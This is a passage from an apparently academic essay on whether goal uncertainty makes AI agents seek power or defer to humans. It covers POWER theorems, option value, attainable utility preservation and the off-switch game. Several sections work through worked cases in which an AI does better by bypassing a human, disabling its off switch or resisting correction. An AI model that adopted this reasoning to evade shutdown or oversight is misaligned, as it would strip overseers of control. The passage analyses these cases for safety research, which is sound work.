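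An agent with a flat goal has no reason to seek or avoid power. The tie-breaking rule in its program determines what it does. It also has no reason to do any work, so it would be of little use to its builder. A useful agent needs a mean that is higher for some states than for others, and the theorems apply to that mean.

An agent with equal credences in goals A, B and C expects the same reward from every final outcome, but no reward at the start or the hub, where all three goals give none. It therefore has no preference among the final outcomes but prefers to reach one sooner. When the candidate goals disagree about outcomes but agree that something, such as delay, is bad, averaging cancels the disagreement and preserves the shared aversion.

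A nearly flat mean shows the same effect to a lesser degree. In the corridor, the left door leads to L, and the right door leads to R and then to S. If an agent's rewards are 3 for L, 1 for R and 5 for S, and its discount factor is 0.9, going left is worth 27 and going right and on to S is worth 41.4. If averaging over many candidate goals pulls these rewards together, to 3 for L, 2.98 for R and 3.02 for S, going right is still better, because shrinking all the differences in proportion doesn't change which policy is best. For the same reason, a count over the six permutations is unchanged, even though the advantage of going right has fallen from 14.4 to 0.144. If opening the right door reduced the agent's total reward by 1 under every candidate goal, an agent with the original rewards would still open it, but an agent with the averaged rewards would not.

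The average gain from having a choice shrinks as an agent averages over more candidate goals. Suppose an agent is going to get one outcome but could give something up for the option of choosing a second one instead. It has $n$ equally likely candidate goals, and each goal gives each outcome an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When $n$ is 1, the choice raises the average reward from 1/2 to 2/3, as in the calculation of POWER, a gain of about 0.167. When $n$ is 2, the agent compares averages of two rewards, which tend to lie closer to 1/2, and the gain falls to about 0.117. For larger $n$, it is roughly $0.163/\sqrt{n}$.

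That is an average over many agents. Any one of them knows both of its mean rewards and will pay only if the second outcome is better by more than the price. Suppose the price is 0.05 under every candidate goal:

| Candidate goals | Average gain from the choice | Share of agents that would pay 0.05 for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.117 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.052 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 11% |
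| 1,000 | 0.005 | less than 0.01% |

Having a handful of candidate goals barely changes how many agents would give something up for a second option, but with a thousand independent candidates, almost none would. If they could have the option without giving anything up, half of the agents would still strictly prefer to have it, however many candidates there were.

### Where goals fail to cancel

The table applies to candidate goals that are independent and equally likely, and a real agent's candidates probably wouldn't be both. They would probably be rival readings of the same instructions, or rival explanations of the same person's behavior, and would agree about a lot. If the rewards that any two candidates give to the same outcome have a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the mean never falls below about 71% of the spread of a single goal, however many candidates there are, because the part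 on which they agree doesn't average out.

Unequal credences have a similar effect. For the spread of the mean, what matters is not how many goals the agent can list but the sum of its squared credences. An agent with a credence of one half in a favorite goal, and the other half divided among 99 others, gets about as much averaging as it would from four equally likely goals. The gain from a second outcome is then about 0.08, around half of what it would be for an agent with one goal. (The same thing can happen if one candidate's rewards are much larger than the others'.)

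More power also gives an agent more than one extra outcome. With 100 independent candidate goals, choosing among 1,000 outcomes instead of having only one adds about 0.09 on average, well above the 0.05 the agent gives up for that choice. Adding options therefore counteracts the effect of averaging over goals, but the gain grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 2 outcomes to 1,000 multiplies the gain by less than six, while going from 1 candidate goal to 100 divides it by about ten.

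Averaging may shrink what an agent gives up for power in the same proportion as what it gains, and then the agent's choice doesn't change. Suppose a factory robot gives equal credence to three goals, each of which rewards making a different product. It can stop work for one step to build a second machine that will double its output from then on. Whichever product it makes, the output it gives up and the output it gains are both worth a third as much, in expectation, as they would be if it knew its goal. The robot therefore builds the machine in exactly the cases where it would if it were sure.

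A resource keeps its full value under averaging if the agent would use it in the same way under every candidate goal. Suppose a delivery robot is unsure which address to go to, but must charge its battery by the same amount to reach any of them. If charging adds the same value to a delivery under every candidate, averaging leaves that added value unchanged. A resource that is useful under every candidate can still lose value, however. The hub gives access to the best outcome under each one, but an agent with equal credences expects only 2.7 there, compared with 8.1 for one that knows its goal.

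Whether averaging removes an agent's reason to avoid shutdown depends on how shutdown is described. If shutdown is one more outcome with a random reward, its average reward is the same as any other outcome's, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. If shutdown means that the agent collects nothing, as with Omohundro's chess robot, then shutdown is bad under every candidate goal. A robot that is unsure whether its builders wanted chess or checkers can play neither once it is off. If it can only play one of them, it has half as much to lose as a robot that is sure of its game, but it still loses something. The second description seems closer to what people usually have in mind when they worry about an AI system resisting shutdown.

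Averaging can even make an agent want more resources. Suppose a robot carries three parcels, and each of its three candidate goals gives a reward of 1 for delivering a different parcel. A small battery is enough for one delivery and a large battery for all three. A robot that knows which parcel matters gains nothing from the large battery. But if it has equal credence in the three goals and can't find out which is its own, it can expect a reward of 1/3 with the small battery and 1 with the large one. It would then give up as much as 2/3 in reward to get the large battery, because it could satisfy all three goals.

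Turner (2022) predicts in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle what an agent that averages many such objectives would do. If control of the world would let the agent satisfy many of its candidate goals at once, as the large battery does, averaging gives it no reason to want control less. If each goal required arranging the whole world differently, the agent could satisfy only one, and control would be worth much less to it than to an agent that knew which goal to choose.

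## The view that expecting to learn one's goal strengthens the pull

A robot with equal credence in goals A, B and C enters A directly if it will learn nothing about its goal by the time it reaches the hub. If it will instead learn its goal from a message at the hub, it can then go on to the right outcome, so going to the hub is worth 8.1 under every candidate goal. Entering A directly is still worth only 3 in expectation. The robot therefore goes to the hub, and it would give up as much as 5.1 in expected reward to do so.

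The message changes the order in which the robot averages and chooses. Without it, the robot has to average over the three goals and then pick the outcome with the highest average, which is 2.7 and is reached through the hub. With the message, the robot picks the best outcome for whichever goal it has, and these best results average 8.1. The average of the best results is never lower than the highest average, because a robot that knows its goal can always do what it would have done without knowing. The difference of 5.4 is what the message is worth to a robot on its way to the hub. The message would be worth nothing to a robot in A, which could no longer act on it. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

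### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967, in a three-page note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and the puzzle that prompted it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a racehorse called Eclipse. The bettor could calculate the horse's probability of winning from just the fact that the champion jockey will ride, or from everything known about the race, and get different answers. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second answer if both calculations are correct. Good answered that an agent who maximizes expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking at more evidence, provided that looking doesn't itself lower the agent's utility.

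The proof works for evidence about goals as well as for evidence about horses. Suppose an agent has credence $p_i$ in candidate goal $R_i$, and plan $j$ has a utility of $u_{ij}$ if that goal is the right one. The agent can first make a free observation, which gives result $e_k$ with probability $P(e_k \mid R_i)$ if $R_i$ is right. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i p_i\,P(e_k \mid R_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i p_i\,P(e_k \mid R_i)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \max_j \sum_i p_i\,u_{ij}$$

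On the left, the agent sees the result and picks the best plan for it. In the middle, it must pick one plan for all the results. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that sees the result can still pick the same plan every time. The last step holds because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each goal, so the middle expression is the value of choosing without looking.

Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the observation has positive value if there is any chance it will affect the decision. It doesn't have to be conclusive. Suppose the message at the hub names the right goal 40% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 30% of the time. A robot that follows it can expect 0.4 times 8.1, or 3.24, which is more than the 3 from entering A directly. But a robot with a credence of 0.8 in A gains nothing from a clue that could only move that credence to 0.7 or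 0.9, because it would choose A either way.

Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if the agent learns no fact it could put into words, as long as it trusts the process that will change its mind. Trust here means that the agent's current credence in each possibility equals the credence it expects, on average, to have afterward. This covers an agent that expects no new observations but plans to think harder about what it wants.

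The theorem has conditions. Observing must not change the situation in a way that matters. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also expect to respond sensibly to what it learns. Someone has no reason to want a test if a worm put in their brain will make them believe the opposite of every result. The theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about the state of the world.

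Information is a form of power on Tarsney's definition, because an agent that gets free information can ignore it and still bring about everything it could before. So an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to want both information and options, and each makes the other more valuable.

### Preference for flexibility

Economists have studied the same motive in people who don't know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers choices among sets of options from which a person will later pick one, such as a choice among restaurants made a week before the meal. Someone who knows what they will want can judge each menu by its best dish. If this person likes fish best, then a restaurant that serves fish and steak is no better than one that serves only fish. Kreps allows for people who strictly prefer the longer menu to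 either of the short ones. Given some consistency conditions, Kreps proved, such a person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu $x$ is then

$$V(x) = \sum_s \max_{z \in x} U(z, s)$$

where $s$ is a possible taste, $z$ is a dish on the menu, and $U(z,s)$ is how much the dish is worth under that taste, with the likelihood of the taste already built in. POWER has the same structure. It takes the best available course of action for each goal separately and then averages the results, so goals play the part of tastes, and the set of visit distributions plays the part of the menu.

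For a robot that expects the message, a hub that leads to all three outcomes is worth 8.1, one that leads to two is worth 5.4, and one that leads to a single outcome is worth 2.7. It would give something up to keep any of the three open. A robot that is sure it wants B would not care if someone closed off A and C. So in a fully predictable environment, an agent that knows its goal needs only a route to its favorite outcome, though it might want spare options if it were unsure about something else, such as whether that route would stay open. An agent that expects to learn its goal has a reason to keep options it will probably never use.

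Kreps's theorem starts from a person's choices, so it shows only that the person acts *as if* unsure. Many different lists of possible tastes can fit the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend the analysis to a richer set of choices and obtain a unique list. They also take up a later suggestion by Kreps that the model could describe people who can't foresee everything that might happen. On this reading, an agent could value flexibility without being able to say what its candidate goals are. But an observer still couldn't infer the agent's credences from its choices, because an agent with a credence of 0.5 in a goal acts just like one with a credence of 0.1 in a goal whose rewards are five times as large, if they are otherwise alike.

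### A goal that arrives at a random time

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues study an agent that acts for a while without knowing its goal and then learns it completely. They model this as a game between a human, who knows the true reward function, and an assistant, which knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. At a random step, the human tells the assistant the true reward function. The assistant's actions don't affect the timing, and it can't learn anything about its goal before then. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver who has no customer yet and waits where many likely customers are quick to reach, or to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders.

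Once the agent knows its goal, it should follow an optimal policy for it. The question is what it should do beforehand. Let $t$ be the step at which it learns, and $s_i$ the state it is in at step $i$. The expected value of what it does until then, expressed as an amount per step, is

$$(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\Big]$$

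The left-hand part is the mean reward the agent collects up to and including the step at which it learns its goal. Only the mean matters there, as in the case without learning. The right-hand part is the POWER of the state the agent is in when it learns, discounted for the wait. POWER appears because the agent will from then on act optimally for its true goal, and POWER is defined as the average value of doing so.

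We can check the formula on a robot that will learn its goal at step 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it is at the hub by then, it has collected nothing, and the POWER of the hub is 1, so the total is $0.9^2$, or 0.81. If it has entered A, it collects a mean reward of 1/3 at step 1, which contributes 0.03. The POWER of A is also 1/3 and contributes 0.27, for a total of 0.30. Dividing the two totals by $1-\gamma$ turns them back into 8.1 and 3.

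Turner and colleagues point out that if the mean reward function is flat, the agent's actions before it learns its goal can't affect the reward it expects in that period, so it should simply maximize its expected discounted POWER at the moment it learns. The same agent would be indifferent to power if it were never going to learn its goal. An agent should also maximize its expected POWER at the moment it learns if it is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, since the reward from any finite wait is then negligible.

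If every state has the same POWER, the agent should maximize mean reward until it learns its goal. This applies to an agent that can move from any state to any other in one step, because it has no options to lose. Nothing the agent does before learning makes any difference if mean reward and POWER are both the same in every state, or if it gives no weight to future rewards. As the expected wait before learning grows without limit, an agent that discounts the future can do no better than maximize mean reward, so the agent that never learns is the limiting case.

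### A fixed chance of learning at each step

The formula becomes easier to use if the agent has the same chance $p$ of learning its goal at every step. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption when one knows only the average wait, because it adds as little as possible to what one knows. For example, an average wait of 20 steps gives a $p$ of 1/20. The agent's problem is then the same at every step until it learns, so it can follow a single policy. They prove that it should act exactly like an agent that is certain of the reward function

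$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

and has a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar V(s)$ is the average of the state's optimal values over the candidate goals. This is also a practical gain, because computers can solve ordinary decision processes efficiently, while problems with hidden information are very hard in general.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a $p$ of 0.1, $R'$ is 0.9 at the hub and about 0.63 in each of the three outcomes. Before it learns its goal, the robot acts as if it had a goal that rewards being at the hub more than being in A, B or C, even though none of the candidate goals rewards being at the hub. An observer who saw only this behavior might think the robot wanted power for its own sake.

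How likely must learning be before the hub is worth the detour? Suppose there are $n$ outcomes and $n$ equally likely goals, each of which rewards a different outcome. The robot's only useful chance to learn comes on its arrival at the hub, because after the next step it can no longer change its outcome. If it learns in time, it gets the full reward, and otherwise it has a chance of $1/n$ of having picked the right outcome. Going to the hub is therefore better than entering A directly if

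$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\Big(p + \frac{1-p}{n}\Big) > \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{1-\gamma}{(n-1)\,\gamma}$$

The threshold is low for most values of $n$ and $\gamma$:

| Number of candidate goals | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
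| 100 | 0.11% | 0.010% | 0.001% |

With three goals and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot goes to the hub even if its chance of learning its goal is just over 0.5%. So averaging removes the pull toward the hub only if the agent is almost certain that it won't learn its goal in time.

The threshold falls as the number of goals rises because the robot loses less expected reward by delaying. With 100 goals and no further information, it has only a 1% chance of picking the right outcome, so delaying that outcome by a step barely lowers its expected reward. The threshold would not fall nearly as far if going to the hub instead reduced the reward by a fixed amount under every goal. For example, if the right outcome is worth 9 by either route but going to the hub subtracts 1, the robot needs about a 17% chance of learning its goal when there are three candidates and an 11.2% chance when there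 are 100. The threshold would stay above 11.1% however many goals there were.

Confidence in one goal also weakens the pull. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that is more than 90% sure its goal is A enters A directly, even if it is certain to find a message at the hub, because the delay would reduce its expected reward more than the risk of being wrong does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would have to be more than 99% sure to do the same.

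The pull gets stronger if the robot can wait at the hub. In the original example, it has to leave after one step. If it could stay as long as it liked, it would go to the hub whenever $p$ was above the threshold in the table and remain there until it learned its goal. With three goals, a discount factor of 0.9 and a $p$ of 0.1, being able to wait raises the value of going to the hub from 3.24 to about 4.26, even though the robot would on average learn its goal only at step 10. If it knew exactly when the message would come, it would be willing to wait until step 10, or step 109 with a discount factor of 0.99.

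### From a tendency to an incentive

If each of the factory's 300 robots knows its own goal, 200 go to the hub. If all are equally unsure of their goals and expect to learn nothing, none go. If all are unsure but expect to find a message at the hub, all 300 go, including the 100 whose goal turns out to be A and who would have done better to enter A directly.

Thorstad's objection that an agent has no reason to act on permuted versions of its goal is fair if the agent knows its goal. But an agent that is unsure of its goal and expects to learn it thinks that some of those other goals might be its own, so it plans for each of them, weighted by its credence. The tendency to seek power that the theorems describe across many agents therefore becomes an incentive for each such agent.

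The incentive is more widely shared, but not stronger than average. A robot that is sure of B or C gains 8.1 by going to the hub instead of A, and a robot that is sure of A loses 0.9. The average over the three goals is 5.1, which is also what an unsure robot gains if it expects the message. So an unsure agent wants the hub more if it expects to learn its goal than if it expects to learn nothing, but less than it would if it were sure of B.

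An agent that expects to learn its goal may also seek POWER where most agents that already know their goals would not. In the detour example from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, two thirds of agents that know their goals prefer a state with a POWER of 2/3 to one with a POWER of 3/4. An unsure agent with a flat mean should go to the state with a POWER of 3/4 if it will learn its goal on arrival, because it can expect more reward there.

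The agent's credences also let it compare options that an ignorant observer can't. In Tarsney's example, agents that are easy to please prefer to rule out one of three outcomes, while agents that are hard to please prefer a 3/5 chance of their favorite.

Now suppose a single agent has a credence of $q$ that it is easy to please, and will learn its exact preferences after picking an option but before using it. Ruling out an outcome is worth 1 if the agent is easy to please and 1/2 if it is not, so its expected value is $0.5 + 0.5q$. The other option is worth 4/5 or 3/5 respectively, for an expected value of $0.6 + 0.2q$. The agent should therefore rule out an outcome if $q$ is above 1/3. Once the candidate goals have credences and a common scale, every state has a definite POWER and every pair of options is ranked. An observer who doesn't know the agent's credences still can't predict what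 it will do.

An agent's credences about its goals also determine which differences between states matter to it. If the agent does not care how it counts sheep under any of its candidate goals, the many states of Thorstad's Dreamland are worth no more to it than one state.

### Keeping options and acquiring more

Turner and colleagues used their result to argue for caution about side effects, not to warn about power-seeking. One such side effect is a robot breaking the furniture because that is the fastest way across a room. A designer who forgot to mention the furniture may correct the robot later, but the furniture will already be broken. An agent that expects to be corrected has a reason to avoid changes that would stop it from doing what it may later be told to do.

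Their inspiration was a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which gives an agent a task and a set of randomly generated extra goals. At each step the agent pays a penalty if its action changes how well it could achieve the extra goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the same for an increase as for a decrease. To show the resemblance, Turner and colleagues rewrote the reward function of the agent that is waiting to learn its goal as

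$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\bar V_{\text{baseline}} - \bar V(s_i)\Big)$$

where $\bar V_{\text{baseline}}$ is the average optimal value the agent could expect to have at that step if it had followed some fixed policy, such as doing nothing.

Unlike the AUP penalty, this expression has no absolute value in it. Suppose doing nothing leaves an agent able to get 10 under whatever goal it learns, breaking its own tool reduces this to 6, and taking someone else's tool increases it to 14. With a $p$ of 0.1, the weight $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9. The agent loses 0.44 if it breaks its tool but gains 0.44 if it takes the other one. An AUP agent with the same weight would be penalized 0.44 in both cases.

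So the theorem supports only part of the case for caution. It shows why an agent that expects to learn its goal should keep the options it has, but the same reasoning gives it a motive to acquire more. Keeping options often means leaving things alone, which is mostly harmless to others, while acquiring them may mean taking resources that other people need. An agent that keeps its options without seeking more needs some additional motive, such as AUP's penalty for increases. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to their problem, and that the choice between penalizing all changes and penalizing only decreases remains "more of an art than a science".

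The weight $p/(1-p)$ shrinks as the expected correction moves further into the future. It is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, and it approaches 0 as $p$ does. An agent that expects to wait a very long time for correction therefore gives little weight at each step to its future abilities, and in the limit it just maximizes mean reward. Turner's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the paper, mistakenly states that the weight grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 and suggests that AUP becomes more conservative when correction will come later.

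The 2022 paper included a small test of whether preserving abilities pays off when the goal arrives late. The test used two gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. In one, called Options, the agent could reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck permanently. In the other, called Damage, a person paced back and forth in the agent's way, and the agent could bump into them. The test compared an AUP agent with an ordinary agent that followed the best policy for reaching the target. Each episode lasted 20 steps. An agent's score was the reward it had collected in the first 10 steps under a goal it had never seen, plus the most it could have obtained under that goal from where it then stood.

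The AUP agent scored higher than the ordinary agent on 780 of 1,000 randomly generated goals in Options but on only 493 in Damage, about what chance would produce. The researchers didn't know why the results in the two worlds differed. In both worlds, the AUP agent did far better than the ordinary agent on the designers' intended goal, which rewarded reaching the target and penalized the side effect. On the exact opposite of that goal, it did only slightly worse.

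These results are modest evidence that preserving abilities can be useful, but little evidence of what an unsure agent would choose. Neither agent had credences about its goal or expected to learn anything. The researchers built the caution into the AUP agent and did the scoring themselves. They also tried a version without the absolute value, which penalized an agent for gaining abilities and rewarded it for losing them. This version behaved exactly as the AUP agent did, so the two worlds were too simple to distinguish keeping options from acquiring more.

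Turner and colleagues warned that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximize its own POWER in an environment it shares with people. The agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it could better pursue its present objective, or it might go so far away that they could no longer reach it. Neither can happen in Turner and colleagues' model, because the human announces the goal at the same time whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore gather power without risking losing contact with the human who knows its goal.

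## The view that uncertainty leads to deference

If a robot can learn about its goal only from a person, it may have to ask, and the person may want the power to stop the robot as well as advise it. Some researchers argue that an AI system that is unsure of its goal will accept this arrangement, because a person who stops it probably knows something about the goal that it doesn't.

### The off-switch game

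*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game between a human and a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an action that would give the human utility $U$, which could be positive or negative. The human knows whether the action would be good for them but can't write down everything they want, so the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. It aims to maximize the human's utility.

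The robot moves first and has three choices. It can bypass the human, perhaps by disabling the switch, and act at once, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either approves, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to invent the game. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves because she would like the hotel, and her utility then averages 30. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking first therefore has an expected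 utility of 0.6 times 30, or 18.

The general proof is short. If the human approves whenever $U$ is at least 0 and rejects otherwise, deferring always gives the larger of $U$ and 0. Acting gives $U$ even when it is negative, and switching off gives 0 even when $U$ is positive. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

and deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive and could be negative. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, and no reason to press it either. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, since the human's decision is free information about whether $U$ is above or below 0.

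This holds even for a robot that is nearly sure of itself, but the advantage can be very small. Suppose Rob thinks Alice's utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 times 45, or 40.5, so the advantage has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

### When the unknown goal is the AI's own

In the off-switch game, the robot's candidate goals are the utility functions that the human might have, so the human is an authority on which one is right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly states the assumption that the human knows the utility function "by definition". An AI that is unsure of its own goal may have no such authority to consult.

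To see when the result carries over, let $U$ be the utility of the action under the AI's own goal, whatever that turns out to be. Acting and deferring have the same result if the human approves. If the human rejects the action, acting still gives $U$ and deferring gives 0. The difference between them is therefore

$$\text{value of acting} - \text{value of deferring} \;=\; P(\text{reject})\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{reject}]$$

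Deferring beats acting only if the AI's expected utility from the action, given that the human rejects it, is negative. In other words, a rejection has to be such bad news about the action, judged by the AI's own goal, that the AI would want to stop anyway. (If the action looks bad from the start, the AI's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. It then defers only if its expected utility given approval is positive.)

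Suppose the utility of an action under an AI's own goal is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, and the human approves 60% of such actions for reasons unrelated to that goal. The AI learns nothing about its goal from a rejection, so it still expects a utility of 10 from acting. Deferring has an expected utility of only 0.6 times 10, or 6, so the AI does better by bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that when a human decides at random, a robot can never do better by deferring than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

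The human's verdict may also track the AI's goal only some of the time. Suppose it does so with probability $q$, and is otherwise random with the same approval rate. With utilities from −40 to 60, a rejected action is worth −20 on average if the verdict tracks the goal and 10 if it doesn't. Its expected value is $-20q + 10(1-q)$, which is negative if $q$ is above 1/3. With utilities from −10 to 90, the two averages are −5 and 40, so $q$ has to be above 8/9 for the expected value to be negative.

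| | Utility from −40 to 60 | Utility from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 10 | 40 |
| Deferring, if the verdict always tracks the AI's goal | 18 | 40.5 |
| Deferring, if the verdict is unrelated to the AI's goal | 6 | 36 |
| Lowest $q$ at which deferring is at least as good as acting | 1/3 | 8/9 |

So uncertainty does favor deference here, in that the less confident AI will defer to a much less reliable human. But it does so only if the human's verdict has some connection with the AI's goal. A formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for fallible humans shows why. They assume that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

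$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where $\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled at random, as if by lightning. The first is what it gains because the human is more likely to approve of better actions. If $U$ is the AI's own utility and approval doesn't depend on it, $\dot\pi$ is zero. The AI then has no reason to defer, however large its uncertainty $\sigma^2$ may be.

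The human's approval depends on the AI's goal only if the human knows something about that goal that the AI doesn't, and uses the off switch to further that goal. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, describes an AI for which both conditions hold. Its designer writes down a utility function, seals it in an envelope and tells the AI to maximize whatever is written there. The AI guesses that it should make paperclips, but stops when the designer tells it that the function is something else. *updated deference*, a page on LessWrong, notes that people could argue to such an AI that they know something about its ideal target that it doesn't. The result applies fully to this AI, even though the goal is its own, because that goal is by definition what the human wrote.

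Neither condition has to hold for other agents. If an AI's goal depends on how the coin in Arbital's destroyed box landed, no human can tell the AI what its goal is. Or the human may know the goal but not want it achieved. If a robot's goal is to reach outcome B, and the human knows this but would prefer that no robot went there, the human's forbidding the trip is no evidence that going would be bad for the robot's goal. Deferring is worse still if the human's interests are directly opposed to the AI's. With utilities from −40 to 60, a human who approves exactly the actions that are bad for the AI's goal makes deferring worth 0.4 times −20, or −8, so the AI would rather switch itself off than defer.

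The probability $q$ is also the AI's own estimate, so an AI might wrongly doubt that a human knows its goal and ignore them, or defer to a human who doesn't know it.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. This conjecture doesn't require anyone to know the AI's goal. The paper's reasoning is that people will probably end up working against an agent that has one very specific objective, which gives the agent a reason to disempower them. An agent with many candidate goals could have less reason to see any particular person as an enemy. But a person with an off switch seems to fall under the exception. If an AI achieves nothing under any of its candidate goals while it is off, then someone who might switch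 it off for unrelated reasons threatens all of them. So although the conjecture may be a reason to expect such an AI to leave most people alone, it isn't much of a reason to expect that it won't interfere with its off switch.

### Humans who make mistakes

An AI whose only goal is to satisfy a human may still have reason to doubt the human's decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler would have trouble recognizing a driving problem, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. If a robot is completely certain of $U$, deferring is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake.

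Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less sure of itself, but too much uncertainty would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy observation of what a customer wants, and varied how uncertain it was. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. For an AI with a goal of its own, extra uncertainty would have the same drawback, and the benefit would depend on whether the human's verdicts were a good guide to that goal.

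Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting. Suppose Rob thinks that Alice's utility from the hotel is between −10 and 90, and that her answer will be wrong with probability $\epsilon$, because she mishears the question or deceives herself, or because Rob mishears her. Asking is then worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, which is less than the 40 from booking at once if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Rob would tolerate far more error if it were less sure that she would like the hotel. With utilities from −40 to 60, asking is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$ and is better than booking at once until $\epsilon$ reaches about 31%.

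A limit of 1.2% is about as strict as a $q$ of 8/9. At that $q$, the human answers at random one time in nine, but a random answer is "yes" 90% of the time, so the human rejects only about 1.1% of good actions. In both versions, the main risk for the AI is that the human will stop it from doing something valuable.

If the goal is the AI's own, its allowance for error has to cover slips, misunderstandings, and every case in which the human gives a considered and honest answer that reflects human interests instead of the AI's goal. An AI that is 90% sure an action serves its goal would defer only if it thought such cases were very rare.

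Neth also distinguishes deferring, where the AI has to accept the answer, from learning, where it hears the answer and then decides for itself. If Rob could learn Alice's answer before deciding, it would never expect to do worse than by booking at once. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while learning is worth exactly 40 because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. The same is true of an AI with its own goal. Deferring beats acting exactly when the AI would choose to stop after hearing a rejection, so in this game an off switch that the AI can't override never gives it anything that advice wouldn't.

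Whether an AI defers therefore depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. Neth sees this as a serious problem. The off-switch game was attractive partly because designers wouldn't have to specify the right goal, but specifying the right prior over goals may be just as hard. In one of Neth's cases, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident that people would want this, and thinks they might give a misleading answer, it may go ahead without asking.

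Neth also argues that some agents don't always value learning, because they don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it could be misleading, and an agent whose credences are ranges instead of exact numbers may refuse it too. The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating takes so much computation that a real AI could only approximate it, so an AI that understands its own limitations couldn't be certain of this.

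This argument is strongest if the AI has to decide what to do after hearing the answer. If the human is always right and the answer takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as acting for every possible value of $U$, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to refuse to defer. Neth acknowledges that the two problems arise in different versions of the game. When the answer is binding, the AI may refuse to ask because the answer could be wrong. When it isn't binding, the AI may refuse to listen, or may listen and then ignore the answer. An AI unsure of its own goal could fail to defer in any of these ways, even if the human knew that goal well.

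Booking a hotel without asking is much less alarming than disabling an off switch. The game treats them alike because either way the human can't stop the action. But a real AI could book the hotel without asking and never consider disabling its off switch, so a failure to defer in this model doesn't always mean the AI would resist being shut down.

### What the human and the AI each know

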